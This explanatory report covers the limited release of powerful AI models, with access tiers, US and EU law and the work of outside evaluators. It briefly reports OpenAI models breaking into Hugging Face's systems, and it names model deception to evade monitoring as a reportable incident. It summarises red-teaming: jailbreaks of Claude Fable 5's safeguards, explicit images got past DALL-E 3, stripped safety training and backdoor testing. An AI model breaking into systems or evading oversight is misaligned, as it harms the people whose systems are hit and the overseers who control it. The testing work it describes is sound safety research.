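# Developer Responsibilities in the Limited Release of Powerful Generative Models

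## What is a limited release, and why do developers use one?

A limited release makes an AI model available only to people or organisations that its developer has chosen or approved. Some writers call it a gated release. It falls between internal use, in which only the developer's staff run the model, and general release, in which anyone who accepts the ordinary terms can use it. Developers have released text and image generators this way since 2019. In 2026 the US developers Anthropic and OpenAI did the same with models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

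One model can go through more than one of these arrangements. Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's systems. It also had outside groups, including government bodies, test the model, and in April it gave a small number of partners access for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic described these steps in the model's system card, a developer's published report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. This was the first system card Anthropic had published for a model it was not making generally available. The company added in a footnote that its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the restriction.

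### Who gets in

Developers let people in for different reasons, and the reason affects what the two sides owe each other.

An outside evaluator is independent of the developer and gets access to a model to test it. One such evaluator, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested Mythos Preview on hacking puzzles and simulated multi-step attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*, the institute found it more capable than earlier available models but unable to attack well-defended networks reliably on its own. Much of this work is simpler, with red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weak points) writing prompts and judging the outputs. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes how testers of the image generator DALL-E 3 found ways to get sexually explicit pictures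 past its safeguards. OpenAI then used a language model to expand the testers' prompts into a larger set for automatic testing.

Developers use limited releases partly because early customers want the product. OpenAI gave GPT-3, its 2020 text generator, to vetted developers and companies that could build commercial services on it. The developer earns revenue and learns how people use the model outside the laboratory. Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, made the case for learning this way in Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022): "There's a lot you can't predict". He also cited competition, saying that some of OpenAI's researchers could see competitors catching up.

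Developers may use a limited release when specialists need capabilities that the public version does not provide. As of late 2026, Claude Mythos 5.2 is available only to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists, who apply through the verification programmes described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A standing scheme of this kind is called a trusted access programme, in which applicants prove who they are and what work they do to receive those capabilities.

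In practice these roles overlap. OpenAI was selling GPT-3 to businesses while scholars were still testing it for bias, and Sandhini Agarwal of its policy team conceded to Vox that this perhaps "should change for future models". The cyber defenders who received Mythos Preview were also paying customers, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word), though Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover their use. A security firm in that position may find faults in the model, but its main business is finding faults in software, and it should not count as an independent check on Anthropic.

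An insider is anyone with authorised access to the restricted model, whatever their reason for having it. Insiders are the developer's staff and contractors, the approved users (the people and organisations admitted to the limited release) and the approved users' own staff. This is wider than the everyday sense of the word, since it covers an analyst at a partner bank who has a login. It doesn't cover a thief who steals that login, because the thief's access isn't authorised.

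### Dual use and safeguards

A bug in OpenBSD, a free operating system, shows why a developer might want to choose its users. Anthropic's researchers used the company's model to scan the system's code and found a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash any server running it by sending a couple of pieces of data. Anthropic told the maintainers, who published a fix on 25 March 2026. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, traced the fix in the public record of the code. An attacker who found the flaw first could have used it to knock servers offline. Finding software flaws is therefore dual use, meaning useful for both protective and harmful purposes, and a request to look for bugs in networking code looks the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker.

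Safeguards stop or detect misuse. They include refusals trained into the model, controls on accounts, monitoring, and classifiers, which are separate automated systems that flag risky requests or answers and may block them or only record them. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's classifiers sort cybersecurity requests by how much harm they could do. *Section 3*, an online summary of the system card's chapter on the subject, gives vulnerability detection as an example of ordinary dual use and exploit development as an example of high-risk dual use. An exploit is a working program that takes advantage of a flaw. So a request to find the OpenBSD bug would count as ordinary dual use, while a request to write the program that crashes the servers would count as high-risk.

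Anthropic planned to block prohibited uses and most high-risk requests in later models for the public. In the limited release, the classifiers label such exchanges but do not block them, because approved defenders have lawful reasons to ask. Anthropic expected its partners' tasks to include penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission.

A developer can relax safeguards in one field and keep them in others. Mythos Preview kept its real-time classifiers against help with chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic controlled who could be exempt from them. Anthropic has since taken this separation further with Claude Fable 5.2, which is open to the public, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which is not. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific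 research tasks, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards took effect. An approved user therefore gains very little for most work, and the difference is concentrated in the few areas where the developer worries about misuse.

### Hosted access and model weights

How people access a model matters as much as who they are. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the developer. Under hosted access, the weights stay on servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet.

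A developer that hosts its model can monitor use, limit requests, close accounts, repair safeguards or retire the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the developer loses all of these powers over any downloaded copy. Whoever has the copy can also remove its safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a downloadable model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing.

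*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) made the fullest early argument for hosting. Software is both information, which people can copy and share, and a tool, which people can use without seeing how it works. Developers who worried about misuse had mostly asked which information to withhold. Shevlane thought this was bound to fail for dual-use technology, because anyone who knows enough to use the technology for good also knows enough to misuse it. Microsoft's researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often gave offensive answers. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, so users either couldn't generate text or found substitute code online and could use the model without restriction. Developers also can't take information back once they have shared it, and recipients can pass it on.

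Shevlane proposed an alternative called structured access, in which developers let people use a system without giving them the information behind it. This requires two types of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls. Use controls are worth little without modification controls, because a user who has the weights can retrain the model to do what its developer had prevented.

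One objection to limited release is that it leaves power with the developer, which may have a commercial interest in its own decisions. Shevlane accepted this concern and replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He also doubted that publishing a model distributes power in the way critics want, since users can do as they please with the model but have no say in how others use it. This is a fair reply to the case for publishing everything, but the objection still applies when the developer alone writes the rules, as in most limited releases to date.

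*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) shows that hosting and gating are separate decisions. It describes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. A developer can restrict who uses a model at several of these levels, including the downloadable one. Solaiman judged gated downloads unreliable as a technical barrier because researchers share things with colleagues and the developer cannot see them do it. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, planning to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release began. Meta's language model LLaMA, which the company gave to approved researchers, leaked in 2023. Approved users can also get around limits on hosted access by lending out a password, sharing a screen, or training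 a new model on the old one's answers, but the developer can still shut off access to the hosted model.

### From GPT-2 to Mythos Preview

The practice took shape in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, and declined to publish the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed feared misuses, including misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, spam and phishing. OpenAI then combined a staged release with a limited release, which people often confuse. In the staged release, it published increasingly large versions to everyone over nine months, from 124 million parameters (the numbers in the model's weights) in February to 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, it shared the larger versions early with four chosen research organisations, which was a limited release in the proper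 sense. Cornell University studied how readily people fall for machine-written disinformation, the Middlebury Institute studied possible uses by terrorists and extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting the model's output.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages to gain time, but it is hard to say what the delay achieved. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) reports that monitoring of public forums found some talk of misuse, mostly from people without the skill to carry it out, and no sign of anyone building a serious tool. The monitoring could not reveal what governments or capable criminal groups were doing. The forums did not become more menacing as OpenAI published larger versions, which is equally consistent with the delay having prevented little and with the model being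 too weak to be worth abusing. Meanwhile, students had replicated GPT-2, and other developers had released larger models before OpenAI's last stage. Shevlane later declined to count the episode as structured access. The smaller versions were worse at everything, harmful or not, and OpenAI had no control over how people modified them once they were public.

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and let approved users access the model through a web page and a programming interface, partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce disinformation. It sorted proposed uses into those it thought generally safe, those it forbade, and those it would judge case by case.

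DALL-E 2, which turned written descriptions into realistic pictures, followed in April 2022. It raised worries about pornography, political deepfakes and the reinforcement of stereotypes. OpenAI had invited 23 outside researchers to attack the system that February, and one of their main suggestions was to begin with trusted users only. The company capped access at 400 people. Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public* lists 200 OpenAI employees, ten creatives, 165 "company friends" such as board members and relatives of staff, and a few researchers in the remaining places. OpenAI kept the group small so that human reviewers could look at the images.

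By mid-May those users had made over three million pictures. Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported that OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and that reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flags as violations. That is at most 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 images, but the figure excludes violations the company's filters missed and doesn't show what a larger, less friendly group of users would have tried. OpenAI began admitting up to 1,000 people a week, and by September, when it dropped the waiting list, 1.5 million people were making two million images a day. Researchers later got some sexual content past the filters, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used DALL-E 2 at scale to make intimate images of real people without their consent. The preview may be part of the reason, but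 OpenAI also kept the model on its own servers throughout and kept the filters on after it dropped the waiting list.

The purpose of limited release changed with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Earlier limited releases had mostly prepared for a wider one, but Anthropic had no plan to release this model generally. It feared that the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws would speed up attacks if anyone could use it, and it wanted defenders to use that skill first for urgent work. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

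### The developer's five tasks

Any developer that releases a model this way takes on five tasks. It has to assess the model before outsiders use it, and again as outside users find abilities that its own tests missed. It has to select users by deciding what counts as a good reason for access and verifying applicants' identities. It also has to bind users to terms. OpenAI's agreement with its GPT-2 partners, for example, limited them to approved uses and forbade them to pass the model on.

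During the release, the developer has to watch for misuse, which requires records. By default, Anthropic requires users of its Mythos models to accept 30 days of data retention, meaning that their prompts and the model's answers are kept so that misuse can be found afterwards. The developer also has to respond when something goes wrong, as OpenAI did when it deactivated accounts over confirmed violations in the DALL-E 2 preview. Both tasks are far easier when the developer hosts the model. When a GPT-2 partner held its own copy, OpenAI could rely only on a progress update every four weeks and the threat of ending the contract.

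## What do laws and published standards require?

At the end of 2026, two laws on the most capable AI models are in force and a third will soon follow. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

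None of these laws has a category for limited release, so a developer that gives a model to 50 chosen companies has to work out whether each law treats this as a launch or as private testing. Much of what the developer must publish depends on the answer.

### Who the laws cover

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, are large frontier developers. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, and only they face fines. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

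The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

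New York copied these definitions almost word for word in the amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. That would probably include a release like Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, because a launch partner, JPMorganChase, is headquartered there. Fines reach $3 million for repeat violations.

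Neither California nor New York forbids dangerous releases. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators first passed would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Hochul's amendments removed the ban, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Developers therefore still choose between limited and general release. The law firm CMS calls California's maximum fine "hardly a major disincentive" in its commentary *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*.

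The EU has stronger powers. Its heaviest duties fall on general-purpose models with systemic risk. Models qualify mainly because of computing power, though the Commission can also designate a model for its abilities. CMS sees little doubt that Mythos Preview would qualify. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover. In extreme cases, the Commission could also restrict a model's availability in Europe, AI Office director Lucilla Sioli has said, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes longer deadlines for "high-risk" systems, but these are a separate category, and enforcement against providers of general-purpose models still began in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests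 for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models.

### When a limited release counts as deployment

Under California's SB 53, a developer must publish a report when it deploys a model. The law defines "deploy" as letting a third party use, modify or copy a frontier model, or combine it with other software. The definition sets no minimum number of users and does not require public access, so giving a single partner access counts as deployment. New York uses the same definition.

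Both laws make an exception for access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model", so outside evaluators can receive a model before its developer has published anything about it. The exception covers the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing Mythos Preview itself, but not the Glasswing partners, who were using the model to find faults in software, even if Anthropic learned a good deal about the model in the process.

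The words "primary purpose" are ambiguous. A security firm might get a month's free access, report the model's weaknesses to the developer, and also use the model to scan its own clients' code. The developer may have given access to get the model tested, while the firm mainly wanted to use it for client work. Neither law has a rule for deciding whose purpose counts or how to weigh mixed purposes. A developer that wants to delay publication therefore has a reason to describe its early customers as evaluators.

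In the EU, the legal test is whether the developer has placed the model on the market. The AI Act defines this as first supplying the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. This definition also sets no minimum number of customers and has no specific exception for evaluators, although the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. CMS suggests that Anthropic could probably have relied on this exemption for Mythos Preview if it needed to. The argument for the exemption is much stronger for evaluators than for Glasswing's partners, who were using the model on their own software.

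A developer can also influence which laws apply to it by choosing where its approved users are located. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide from a US law firm, advises American providers that want to stay outside the Act to exclude EU use in their contracts. That may not be enough, because the Act also covers some cases in which people in the EU use an AI system's output. CMS considers it unclear whether the Act would reach a model that is blocked in Europe but used to hack computers there. When The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* appeared, the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without getting access, and it had not used its power to designate the model.

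### What the developer must publish or file

In California, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website by the time it deploys a new model. The report gives the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, any generally applicable restrictions on its use, and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement. The RAISE Act has the same requirements.

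The developer need not name the approved users in the report, state how many there are or explain how it chose them. It may also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it keeps the unredacted text for five years and, where it safely can, describes and justifies the redactions. For a model that is good at finding software flaws, these redactions could cover much of what an outsider would want to check.

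A large developer must also publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the use of outside evaluators, the protection of unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company, and the risks of internal use. The developer must review it every year and, after making a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* notes that neither state requires any particular test. But both states can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. If a developer promises to screen every user who is exempt from its biological weapons classifiers and then skips the screening, the attorney general can sue. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

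These laws are least clear about changes to safeguards. A developer must issue a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a model, and its framework must explain how the developer decides what is substantial. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The developer's own test largely determines whether removing a classifier for approved users creates a substantially modified version.

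Some filings go only to the authorities. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a portal they can use. New York requires similar summaries. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement listing their main owners and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, with a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and may add reporting requirements.

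In the EU, a provider may have to notify the Commission about a model before anyone outside the company has used it. The provider must do so within two weeks of discovering that the model meets the threshold for systemic risk, according to WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The provider's duties also apply throughout the model's lifecycle, which the Commission considers to start with the large pre-training run, as Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) notes. This view is hard to reconcile with the exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market.

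The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 and which is voluntary, fills in the details. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes the two main documents the code requires from signatories. The first is a safety and security framework, a high-level account of the developer's processes, which must exist before the model goes on the market. The second is a model report with detailed evaluation results, which is due only when the developer places the model on the market. Signatories must judge a model's systemic risk acceptable before they place it on the market, but they set the criteria for acceptable risk themselves.

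### Which incidents developers must report, and how fast

California and New York both require reports of four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is unauthorised access to, or alteration or theft of, a model's weights that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. The third is a loss of control over the model that causes death or injury. The fourth is the model's use of deception, outside a test designed to provoke it, to get around its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

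The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code sets deadlines in days, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Event | California | New York (from 2027) | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that it occurred | No such category |
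| Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No such category |
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No separate deadline | No separate deadline | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death of a person | No separate deadline | No separate deadline | 10 days |
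| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | No separate deadline | No separate deadline | 15 days |

New York's deadline is much shorter than California's but applies to the same narrow set of events. The Code covers more of what could plausibly go wrong in a limited release, including events that harm no one.

California and New York keep individual reports confidential, but both will publish anonymised, combined information about incidents each year, California from January 2027 and New York from 2028. Neither law requires the developer to warn its approved users about an incident. The fines do not compensate victims, who would have to recover their losses through contract or negligence law.

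### One model, three steps

Suppose a large American developer that has signed the EU Code finishes a powerful cybersecurity model in early 2027 and hosts it on its own servers. In February it gives access to three outside evaluators. In April it admits 50 companies, including some in New York and Germany. In May an outsider logs in with a password stolen from one of the companies.

In February, the developer does not have to publish a transparency report in California or New York, because the evaluators' main purpose is to test the model. It must already have published a framework and, in New York, filed a disclosure statement. It must also send both states summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Neither state's law defines internal use, so it is unclear whether these summaries should cover what the evaluators do. If the developer plans to sell the model in the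 EU, it should already have notified the Commission. The evaluators' access probably falls under the exemption for testing.

The main public duties begin in April. The developer must publish the transparency report by the time the first of the 50 companies gets access. Supplying the German companies places the model on the EU market, so the developer must also give the AI Office a model report. If it had admitted only American companies and barred use in Europe by contract, it could have argued that it didn't have to provide the model report.

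A month later the developer might give ten of the companies extra tools and turn off a classifier for them. Under the Code, access to additional tools can require an updated model report, as Kwon and Casper explain, but only if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe the change has materially undermined its earlier safety case. In the states, the answer would again depend on the developer's own test for a substantial modification.

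The stolen password probably doesn't have to be reported in either state, because the outsider has reached a hosted model but not its weights, and nobody has been hurt. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach is the most likely to apply, but the Code's examples are stolen weights and cyberattacks, and it isn't clear that one stolen login is serious enough.

Now suppose that the outsider uses the model to attack a hospital and a patient dies. The attack didn't involve the model's weights, and it falls far short of a catastrophic risk. Even a far more destructive attack might not qualify, because the definition covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a person would still be directing it. The attack might still count as "loss of control", which neither law defines. The findings that open SB 53 list loss of control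 separately from AI-enabled hacking, which suggests that legislators had in mind a model acting on its own, though one could argue that a developer also loses control of a model when a stranger is using it. The 24-hour rule wouldn't require a report either, since it applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. A death could therefore go unreported under both state laws, while the Code would require a report within ten days, or two if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

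The company that lost the password has no reporting duty under either state law, because it didn't train the model. It could use California's portal as a member of the public. Whether it must tell the developer depends on its contract.

### Why internal use is harder to see

Kwon and Casper argue that these laws give regulators much less information about models that stay inside a company. When a developer sells a model, users complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it, whether or not the developer wants them to. Internal use produces none of this information, even though staff may run versions that have access to the company's code and servers and fewer safeguards. Regulators must therefore rely on what the developer tells them.

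California and New York laws cover internal use, but Kwon and Casper find the coverage thin. Large developers must review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". The regular reports contain summaries without the underlying test data, and regulators cannot independently check them. These summaries normally arrive four times a year, while a model can change every day through further training and new tools. In the EU, if a model never leaves the company, regulators would mostly receive the high-level framework, since the detailed model report is due only when a model goes on the market.

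California's legislators amended SB 53 to replace public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models with confidential summaries, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. The same amendments removed contractors from the law's whistleblower protections. Those protections now cover only the developer's employees who are responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, so they exclude many insiders in a limited release, including everyone at the approved companies. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

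Kwon and Casper accept that detailed filings could expose trade secrets, and that too broad a definition of internal deployment would burden ordinary research. They answer that nuclear and pharmaceutical regulators see far more of companies' work before a product reaches the public, and that other industries have found ways to let regulators verify information without publishing it.

An incident in July 2026 strengthened their case. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI later reported that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, uses the incident to argue that companies cannot assume the AI Act exempts their in-house models. Weil similarly reads the Act as generally excluding internal use unless the model is essential to providing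 a product or service or affects people's rights. Under the state laws, a model's break-in at another company is a critical safety incident only if it causes catastrophic harm, injures someone through loss of control, or involves the kind of deception described above.

A limited release is somewhat easier for the public to monitor than internal use, because the developer must publish a transparency report and some outsiders know what the model can do. But there are fewer of these outsiders than in a general release, many depend on the developer for continued access, and their contracts may restrict what they can say. Once the developer has published the report, neither state requires regular updates on how approved users are using the model, although internal use does have a regular reporting schedule.

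### From voluntary guidance to the Code

Before these laws, developers had mainly voluntary guidance. By 2024 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of companies, universities and civil-society organisations, had published recommendations for releasing foundation models, the large general models on which other products build. The recommendations varied with the model's capability and the type of release, and treated restricted access as a separate category. For the most capable models, the group advised developers to start with restricted access and staged release until they were more confident that they could manage the risks. No regulator enforced this advice, and the group could not fine anyone who ignored it.

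The EU's system now includes much the same advice and gives it more force. GGI, an alliance of professional firms, notes that the guidance on reducing systemic risk includes staging access, vetting users, monitoring for misuse and limiting the release of model weights. A developer can therefore use a limited release as one way to show that it is managing a model's risks.

Signing the Code remains voluntary, and Anthropic has signed it. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* notes that the Commission's guidelines on who falls under the rules are also non-binding. The duties in the AI Act, however, bind every provider within its scope. A provider that doesn't sign the Code must show that it complies in some other way, and Mätzler takes the first information requests as a sign that the AI Office expects providers to have that work ready.

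## What does a developer owe outside evaluators?

An outside evaluator can test only what the developer makes available. The developer chooses the version of the model, decides how many days the evaluator has and what background information to share, and often has a say in what the evaluator publishes. American law leaves almost all of this to negotiation, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

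To run a useful test, evaluators need enough time, a version of the model close to the one the developer will release, a version without safeguards when the question requires it, technical information, and freedom to report their findings. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that evaluators who lack these things may miss a dangerous ability. The developer may then release the model based on that result. Poor access can also cause false alarms, because evaluators can't rerun a test that gave an odd answer.

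### How much time is enough?

The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but developers often give far less. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of two 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had about a week, and that no developer seemed to have given anyone more than 20 days. In three weeks or less, evaluators can run the tests they already have and try well-known tricks. They usually can't design tests for the new model or fix ones that failed, so they mostly find the obvious problems.

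Lack of time limited one outside test of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave an early version to an unnamed outside group, which set the model an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five insights. The model found four of them, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to think of, build and test what Mythos Preview had found. But each attempt involved slow experiments, and the group had time for only a limited number. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview therefore describes the results as lower bounds. It is not known whether the model would have found the fifth insight with more time.

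Anthropic wanted to know whether the model was too weak to automate AI research on a dangerous scale, and a lower bound on its abilities cannot settle that. Anthropic concluded that it was, mainly because employees who had used the model heavily didn't think it could replace them. The company was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026. Like the later 5.2 pair, Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 were one model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using the restricted abilities. Within a few hours, the institute's testers found a jailbreak, a way to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. It got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the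 testers could sometimes get the model to complete several harmful steps of a longer task, but not reliably the whole task. They were still improving the attack when Anthropic released the model.

Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that its cybersecurity safeguards were extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. It expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The institute's reported results came from less than three days of work, too short a period to test that expectation. The institute also warned against judging the safeguards' strength by its speed, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks as it worked.

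Giving outside evaluators more days would not solve everything. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. It said a more confident answer would need "more time, evaluations, and information from the model developer". Part of this shortfall was METR's own, because it needed harder tasks.

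A developer can also release a model without giving an evaluator any time to test it. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without prior testing by the UK institute, although similar American bodies had access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, also reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model. A year earlier, the company said it had given government researchers access to its models at several stages, non-public configurations and data from its classifiers, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

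Later in September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US had reviewed them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The Trump administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then said that the institute would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The institute had tested Anthropic's models for years, but it could not require the company to let it test this one.

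### Which version should the evaluator get?

Which version of a model a developer should give evaluators depends on what they are testing. Evaluators studying what the model could do if misused need a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, and the ability to turn off the classifiers. Otherwise a refusal can look like a lack of ability. They need the launch version, with all safeguards on, to test whether the safeguards work. The UK institute tested hacking ability on early versions of Mythos 5 and tested the final version of Fable 5's safeguards.

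Several private testers of Fable 5's safeguards had to run most of their attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that Anthropic had fitted with very similar safeguards. One of them, Trajectory Labs, had developed an attack against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to make it work against the launch version. If Anthropic had allowed only a week, Trajectory Labs would have spent most of it adapting to the company's changes.

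Anthropic also offered rewards for jailbreaks through a contest with the security company Gray Swan. In the public contest, which used the stand-in, people made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, both for simpler tasks. In a private contest against Fable 5 itself, 2,000 submissions produced none. The results are encouraging, but Anthropic acknowledged that contestants couldn't connect their own software to automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after the safeguards blocked it. Real attackers can rewind, and so could Anthropic's own automated attacker, which completed 5% of its tasks against Fable 5.

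### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, each of which combines access to the model, information about it and time to use both.

Access Level 1 is black-box access. Evaluators send prompts and read the answers but cannot see inside the model. They still get much more than ordinary customers do, including the helpful-only version, saved versions from different points in training, and the ability to turn classifiers off. They also see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which can show whether the model failed at a task or declined to try. The developer tells them the model's standing instructions, the dual-use topics in its training data, how well its safety filters perform, and whether the developer's own tests gave conflicting results. Evaluators get at least 20 business days for their work.

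This level can reveal obvious dangerous abilities and jailbreaks. It is poor at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger, because nobody can try every possible prompt. Charnock and colleagues think it may be enough for a minor update or a model that poses little risk.

Access Level 2, or grey-box access, gives evaluators a limited view of the model's workings. They can see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a particular dangerous answer. An evaluator who asks the question 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer. With the token probabilities, the evaluator can multiply them together and calculate how likely the answer is without waiting for it to turn up. (The calculation covers one exact wording, so the evaluator still has to think of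 the answer.)

Evaluators at this level can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. If a little extra training brings out an ability that prompting did not, the model already had that ability. Evaluators can also see how the classifiers respond to each prompt, which helps them find weak spots faster. Charnock and colleagues recommend this level for models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors.

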